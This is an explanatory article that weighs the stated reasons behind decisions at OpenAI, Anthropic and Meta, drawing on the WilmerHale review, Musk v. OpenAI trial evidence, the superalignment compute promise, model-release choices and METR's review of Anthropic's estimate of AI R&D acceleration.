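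In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, and that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but too fast and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

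It is not publicly known whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had not published it. OpenAI's announcement says WilmerHale briefed the committee several times but doesn't mention a written report. The lawyers may have delivered their findings mostly in spoken briefings.

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's November statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. The lawyers may have meant that Altman had not been candid, or only that the directors sincerely thought so. The summary does not identify any statement that the directors considered misleading, so readers can't tell whether Altman said something false, left something out, or was misunderstood.

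Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported the finding that the old directors had not realised how much dismissing Altman would destabilise the company. Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over". He complained that people "with an agenda" had leaked information to harm OpenAI, and apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care".

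### What former colleagues said under oath

More detail came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's non-profit mission went to trial. Jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had briefly replaced Altman in 2023. Peters (2026) reported in The Verge that Murati said Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews risky releases. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no.

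According to TokenFeed, Murati asked Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the safety board anyway. If this is right, the false statement did not cause the model to skip its review, and her belief depended partly on what Kwon told her, so Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers rather than lied about them.

Murati presented her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" rather than as a complaint about dangerous products. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She still supported his return in 2023 because, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she feared the company was about to fall apart. Fortune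 (2026) reports that when Altman texted her in the days of his dismissal to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

The former directors' testimony also centred on Altman's honesty. Helen Toner described a pattern of poor candour, according to Particle, and Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former board members faulted his honesty and integrity. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so for him at least, the decision was not a reaction to one incident.

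Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of all three to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Altman was responding to Musk's account of himself as the defender of OpenAI's mission, and this testimony has no bearing on whether Altman misinformed Murati. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's own AI company.

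The witnesses also had interests at stake. Murati and Sutskever both left OpenAI in 2024 and founded AI companies, and Toner was defending a decision that had turned out badly for her. But they were testifying under oath about events they had taken part in, and their accounts support one another. Their accounts are also consistent with the board's original statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour before any of them could have been preparing for this trial.

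### Was product safety really not the cause?

The testimony does not refute WilmerHale's finding about product safety, but it makes the finding much less reassuring. A director who learns that the chief executive gave a false account of a safety review might think the product is safe and still conclude that she can't trust him. If she dismissed him for dishonesty, a lawyer could truthfully report that product safety was not the cause. Most readers of that report would believe that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

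Murati's story is relevant to the dismissal only if the directors had heard it or something like it. At least one matter they did know about may have involved safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the "red flags" that led the board to dismiss Altman. This fits WilmerHale's account of lost trust if the directors objected because nobody had told them about the deployment, but it contradicts the summary if they thought the deployment itself was unsafe. The lawyers interviewed members of the old board and presumably asked them about this, but the summary does not give their answers.

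The directors most likely acted because they had stopped believing what Altman told them, including some of what he told them about safety. WilmerHale's finding, the board's November statement and Murati's phrase "completely management related" are all consistent with this explanation. The public summary may therefore have given the actual reason accurately but left out what outsiders most wanted to know about it. A company that relies on internal safety reviews needs its executives to describe them truthfully, so a "management" problem of this kind is also a safety problem.

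### What makes an inquiry informative

The most damaging evidence about Cruise came from lawyers Cruise was paying. Cruise had an obvious interest in their finding on intent, since it was facing several government investigations at the time. But the lawyers published the messages, times and conflicting recollections along with their conclusions, so a reader who thinks they were too lenient can argue the case from their own report. OpenAI's summary includes no such material, so readers have no way to test WilmerHale's judgement.

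Cruise published its report partly because a judge at the California regulator had already ordered it to attach the report to a proposed settlement. The Justice Department later gave Cruise credit for investigating thoroughly, making the findings public and sharing some privileged documents. Other regulators could offer companies credit for the same steps. OpenAI's committee could decide for itself how much of its review to release, and it already had what it needed from the review, a basis for keeping Altman.

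An inquiry is also more informative when investigators hear from people outside the company who can contradict it. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators and admitted that its findings rested mainly on Cruise's documents and its employees' memories. One employee said he had offered to show the full video to an analyst at California's utilities commission, but the analyst swore that the employee had not. The lawyers found internal messages that supported the employee, but they never questioned the analyst. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to Microsoft's customers and to other government agencies, and learned from them that the company's early explanations had not given them enough information.

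Readers tend to interpret negative findings too broadly, so these findings need careful wording. The finding of "no intent to mislead" at Cruise applied to regulators, not journalists. "Not product safety" at OpenAI may have ruled out concerns about the models but not concerns about what Altman said about their safety reviews. An investigator can prevent such misreadings by naming the statement, who made it, who heard it and what the speaker knew at the time. Murati supplied most of these details in a few sentences of testimony, more than two years after the dismissal. WilmerHale could have done the same in 2024 for each statement that had led the board to lose trust in Altman, and printed his answer to each.

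## OpenAI's promises on openness, non-profit control and safety research

WilmerHale never produced a written report on Altman's dismissal, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has produced a much fuller record. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million in its first years and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. The case made public the founders' emails from 2015 onwards and Brockman's private journal, and OpenAI published further messages itself because it thought they helped its defence. The public now knows more about these founders' private reasoning than about that of any other AI company's leaders.

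The emails are a good test of OpenAI's early promises to share its research and to remain a non-profit. They mostly predate the company's 2023 promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research. The evidence on that promise comes largely from reporters' anonymous sources.

### Open research, for the time being

When OpenAI announced its launch in December 2015, it said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. It presented this as part of being a non-profit, which could aim to create value for everyone, not just shareholders.

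Within a month, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The writer linked to a blog post making that case. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders on 2 January 2016, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered the same morning.

Sutskever began by summarising the blog post's argument. If AI one day improves very suddenly, in what he called a "hard takeoff", and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware can build the unsafe one using everything OpenAI has published. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share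 the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied, "Yup."

OpenAI (2024) released this exchange soon after Musk sued, to show he had understood that its mission didn't require it to give away its most advanced technology. The post's main text quotes Sutskever but stops just before the words about recruitment, which appear only in the copy of the email at the foot of the page.

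Sutskever's words weaken the 2015 rationale, because the announcement never mentioned recruitment. Other emails also suggest that recruitment was a motive. In November 2015 Brockman wrote that the messaging should appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." OpenAI couldn't match what Google paid, but it could offer openness, and many scientists want to publish. Recruitment was therefore an unstated reason for openness, though probably not the only one, since Sutskever mentioned it in an aside and wasn't trying to list every argument for publishing.

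OpenAI was more candid about the other half of the email. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk his proposed answers to a fact-checker at Wired magazine. One said that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Anyone who followed the company closely could have known that its openness might not last.

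The email also supports the safety reason OpenAI gave later, when it began to withhold work. OpenAI's founders were already giving one another that reason in private in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product, so nobody invented it afterwards to excuse commercial secrecy, as critics suspected. The email can't show that safety was the operative reason for any particular decision years later, when OpenAI had a business to protect.

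### Why the non-profit needed investors

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company, which the non-profit's board would control. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. In the draft, OpenAI explained that it expected to need "many billions of dollars" for computers and staff, and had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit.

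The founders had been making this argument to one another for nearly two years. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever estimated that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. The next day, Brockman reported Musk's view that a non-profit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and said that he and Sutskever agreed.

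Donations were far smaller. OpenAI says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes a possible larger gift from Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation funded AI safety work. Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, about 1% of Sutskever's estimate. Brockman said in court that OpenAI's spending on computing had grown from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

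The shortage of money was still a forecast in 2017 and 2018, though. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the following year, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that the money in hand should last about two years. Nine days later Musk, who was the one insisting on speed, wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". If anything, the forecast of how much OpenAI would need was far too low. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would have taken on investors in 2019 if it had not expected to run short, so the need for capital was almost certainly a real reason for doing so.

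### The negotiations with Musk

In 2017 the founders came close to creating a for-profit company with Musk in charge. He wanted more than half the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. That September he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a business that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The founders called this a "b-corp".

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI later gave the same reason in public for turning him down. AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman repeated it on the witness stand. The public rationale clearly matches the internal record, and the email is strong evidence because Brockman and Sutskever sent it to the man they were refusing.

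The same email also addresses Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too. "Your stated reasons have changed," the two wrote, "and it's hard to really understand what's driving it." They had worked with him for almost two years and were negotiating alongside him, but still couldn't identify his real reason for wanting the job.

They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions. They were explaining why they had been slow to object to Musk's control. They had thought their own shares were good enough and had not worried about the rest. The admission doesn't show that they wanted a for-profit company in order to get rich, but it does show that the shares mattered to them.

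Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### Brockman's journal

Two days after that exchange, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the non-profit. On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote in his journal that "we truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".

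Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also heard the Apple and Meta cases, cited Zilis's email and the line about lying when she sent the case to trial in January 2026. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and, unlike most companies that make this complaint, published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) so that readers could check.

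| What Musk's filing quoted | What the longer extract adds |
|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. | He was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was philanthropic and also a b-corp or an ordinary company. |
| The others concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". | Brockman added that it wasn't clear how to get there, and that they would prefer the non-profit to joining Musk's car company, Tesla. |
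| They "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". | He then drafted what they could say, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. | He called this a "realization" after a meeting with Musk that had gone well. |

The first row is the most damaging to Musk, who presented himself to the court as the defender of the non-profit. His filing cut his words to hide that he was planning to move beyond the non-profit. In the same call he said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

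The line about lying also looks better for Brockman in the longer text. He was deciding what he could honestly tell Musk, and he rejected a promise that he thought might prove false. But he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI replies that nobody told Musk they had accepted his terms. Even if that is true, Brockman could have misled Musk without accepting them. He told Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money within the non-profit. Six days later he wrote that maybe they should "just flip to a for-profit", and that "making money for us sounds great and all", according to AIChief's *His story will correctly be that we weren’t honest with him*.

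OpenAI's post was also selective. It did not address an entry in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would "take me to $1B" (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him about the $1B remark at trial, after Brockman had disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). Brockman testified that the journal was painful and deeply personal, but that "there's nothing in there I'm ashamed of".

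### What one founder's journal can show

Brockman's private journal is about the best possible evidence of what he thought, because he was not writing to persuade a colleague or leave a flattering record for a court. However, people also use journals to try out ideas that they later drop. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", but he and Sutskever did not remove Musk, who left by choice three months later. OpenAI quotes another line from the same entry, which says Sutskever felt that they morally shouldn't push Musk out.

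Brockman was only one of several people who had a say, but his notes also record what the others told him. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a non-profit. Altman said his own views were "weakly held" and mattered much less to him than keeping the other two happy. If Altman meant it, Brockman and Sutskever were likely to get whatever they wanted, so Brockman's motives mattered more than if he had been just one vote out of three.

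That was in 2017. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company 16 months later, Musk had left and the non-profit's board had eight members, five of whom didn't work for OpenAI. One of the five was Karnofsky, who had disliked the idea in 2017. Brockman's journal from that year can't explain why any of them agreed to it. If Altman was telling the truth when he wrote to Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI, a wish for shares doesn't explain his part well either.

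The November notes end with Brockman and Sutskever's ranked list of options, which OpenAI published. Their first choice was a b-corp with a suitable control structure, their second was a non-profit "w/ lots of funding", and their last was leaving to start something of their own. They preferred the first even though the second would have solved the money problem, which suggests that capital was not the only thing that mattered.

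So something besides the shortage of capital was influencing them. It may have been the wish to pay staff in shares, which the 2019 announcement did mention. Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. It may also have been the prospect of becoming rich, which the announcement left out. For Brockman, at least, the public explanation in 2019 was probably true but incomplete.

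### A verdict about timing

When Gonzalez Rogers earlier refused Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion, she called some of the emails "highly suggestive". But she thought it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and she noted evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

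The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, and had sued only after starting a rival company, xAI. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final decision. She accepted the unanimous verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, DW reported.

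The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits on their verdict form. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. In the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the verdict neither supports that claim nor clears them of it.

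The verdict fits one part of OpenAI's defence. Time limits like these generally start when a person knows, or should know, about the conduct they are complaining about, so the jurors probably thought Musk had learned enough about OpenAI's commercial plans years earlier. This reasoning applies only to Musk, because members of the public who believed the 2015 announcement had not seen the emails.

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, still controlled by a non-profit, which held shares in it worth about $130 billion in January 2026. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that this is control "in form", and that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder. It also points out that the law protects such promises poorly if private individuals have to sue to enforce them.

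### A fifth of the computing power

In his January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put increasing effort into safety, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". By July 2023 OpenAI had investors, and it made a safety promise that sounded unusually easy to check.

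OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI said it would put a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly specialised chips) into the problem over four years. The announcement ended by inviting researchers to apply for jobs, so the promise, like that of openness in 2015, was partly an offer to recruits.

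Ten months later the team no longer existed. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned within days, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI folded the team's work into its broader research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. Its budget came from the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions.

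Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. In its exit agreements at the time, OpenAI threatened to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so and he hadn't known about the clause. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

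### Did OpenAI break the promise?

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, which is a fixed amount, though many readers missed that detail. In a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had 100,000 chips that month, the promise would cover 20,000. If its supply then doubled every year, it would have 1.6 million chips by July 2027, and 20,000 would be just over 1% of them.

OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the amount over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the last year. If the promise meant 20% each year, OpenAI broke it almost at once. It could still keep a promise to provide most of the amount in the last year, although the team it had called its "chief basic research bet" no longer exists.

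Five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

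The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, because it said that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute" to making superintelligent systems safe. But it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it has replaced its promise with an easier one. Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date", which makes the commitment sound larger than it was.

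The leaders' reasons for refusing the team's requests are much less clear, because no internal message explaining a refusal has come out. Leike blamed the company's priorities. Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage grew worse after the board tried to dismiss Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. In a post answering Leike, Altman and Brockman put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones, so they may have come to doubt the team's approach. But they published the post after the team had collapsed, and this may be a justification they came up with later.

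It is also unclear whether OpenAI made the promise sincerely. A company can intend to provide chips and later find that it needs them for a popular product. But a company that seriously intends to hand over a fifth of its computing power will normally work out how to measure that share, and the team apparently never received a method. The four years end in July 2027. Unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much it has since used for this research, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it kept the promise.

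## AI companies' reasons for releasing, withholding and reporting

Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public, but nothing comparable has come out about most of the decisions AI companies have made since. Outsiders may have only the announcement, a few quoted messages, or the word of an evaluator who has read the company's files but can't show them to anyone.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a much smaller version. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

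Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention. No internal record of the decision to withhold the model has come out, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The indirect evidence mostly favours OpenAI. Its founders had agreed privately in January 2016 that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building powerful AI, and in 2019 the company had no product to protect through secrecy. But attention was useful to OpenAI, which announced its new for-profit company a month after withholding the model. The eventual release fits both explanations, since a company that only wanted attention would have had no reason to keep withholding the model once reporters had moved on.

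In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

Few corporate explanations are that candid. OpenAI named its commercial reason in the report, and one of its leaders later ranked it above safety. His ranking suggests that OpenAI would have kept the details secret for competitive reasons alone. If so, safety was a reason for secrecy but not the deciding one. Readers of the report alone could easily have assumed that the two reasons mattered equally.

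### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the general public. It gave access to selected companies and organisations, many of which build or maintain widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that defenders needed time to fix them before attackers had similar tools.

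Others offered less flattering explanations. Some thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. TechCrunch reported the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from distilling the model (training a cheaper one on its answers) and to reserve its best product for large corporate customers. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

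The security rationale has the best support because outsiders tested part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The security firm AISLE responded to Anthropic's claims by showing that small, cheap models could spot some of the same software flaws when given the relevant code. That weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, but finding a flaw in a few preselected lines is much easier than finding one in a whole operating system.

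The computing explanation has some documentary support too. In March, Fortune found a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. The company described the model in the draft as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. It also warned of the cybersecurity risks, so it was already citing security before reporters began asking about a shortage of chips. Such drafts are useful evidence because the company wrote them before deciding what to emphasise.

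However, Anthropic could have rationed an expensive model through a high price or a waiting list, without choosing users by whether they maintain important software. Its choice of partners fits the security rationale better than it fits a simple shortage. The choice also fits the distillation theory reasonably well, since large companies with contracts are less likely to copy a model than anonymous customers are, but no document has come out to support that theory. Anthropic certainly got a great deal of publicity, but that doesn't show that it restricted the model for marketing.

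No public message shows Anthropic's leaders weighing these considerations. Danger was probably one of their actual reasons for holding the model back, and cost may have been another. The evidence can't show whether Anthropic would have released an equally dangerous model in April if it had been cheap, or how long it would have held back a safe but expensive one.

### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

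More of a company's internal reasoning can become public when a state sues it after a product's release. In January 2026, New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta made public internal messages from early 2024 about AI characters, chatbots that adopt a personality and that some people use as companions. According to Reuters, safety staff had warned that the chatbots could hold romantic or sexual conversations, including with minors. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child-safety policy, wrote that a product that let adults create romantic characters who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible".

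According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and Meta's narrative to rest on "general principles of choice and non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's AI group had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18. One message in the filing supports this reply, since it records roughly those instructions, but the reply doesn't address the employee's complaint about parental controls.

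These messages are weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons than his own email about cosmetic-surgery filters, because they are other people's reports of what he wanted. A manager who says "Mark decided" may be trying to end an argument. The meeting summary mentions the policy and its public explanation together, which could mean that he chose "choice" as a convenient justification or, equally, that he believed in it, as he appears to have done in the filters case, and wanted the company to say so.

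One of Meta's earlier public statements is harder to defend. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Stone said that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. But the examples came from the document that told staff what the chatbots were allowed to say, and Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved it. Unless another policy overruled that document, Stone misstated Meta's policy, whether or not he knew about the approval.

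In October 2025 Meta announced a control that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, about a year and a half after its staff asked for something similar. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. No internal record of either decision is public, so outsiders can't tell how much the bad press contributed.

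### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers the possibility that AI will speed up AI research so much that models advance faster than people can keep them safe. The company set an early warning threshold at a doubling of the pace. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, assessed this danger among others. The same day, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

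METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in that version than in the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

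In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at the time was low. METR also concludes that those models may plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public wording was true as a best guess, but it left out the most important doubt, which was that research may already be twice as fast. Readers told that this has "not yet" happened will assume it is some way off. If they knew that the company's own estimate was just under double, they would want to know what it plans to do next. No message explaining why the two versions differed has come out. Anthropic may have cut the sentence about uncertainty while removing figures to protect confidentiality, though it is hard to see how a competitor could use an admission of uncertainty.

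In Anthropic's favour, METR could compare the two versions only because the company gave it the private one. The company had also invited criticism before. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that the model could not automate research in key fields. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

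### What METR could see

METR's main study ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff examined test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

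The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. For instance, if the best scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9.

| How METR estimated the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
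| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is too narrow for most purposes because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed difficulty of the tasks can produce almost any figure in the second row, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure in the third row may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

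Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old pace. Anthropic's later, unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Outsiders had been missing the most recent part of the trend, which the company could see.

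*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. People inside the company disagreed about this, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

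In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a speedup that large could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally and only the work gets faster, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

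The arithmetic depends on simple assumptions, but it shows why a company's choice of measure matters. Anthropic could truthfully describe the same research as "12 times faster" to one audience and "less than twice as fast" to another. Outsiders may suspect it of overstating the effect as well as understating it. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in its staff's productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold acceleration of their work was very unlikely.

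### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause of the acceleration, which readers would need to judge whether the threshold applied. Mowshowitz says they included its analysis of possible bottlenecks, without which readers can't judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR told readers where something important was missing and admitted that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

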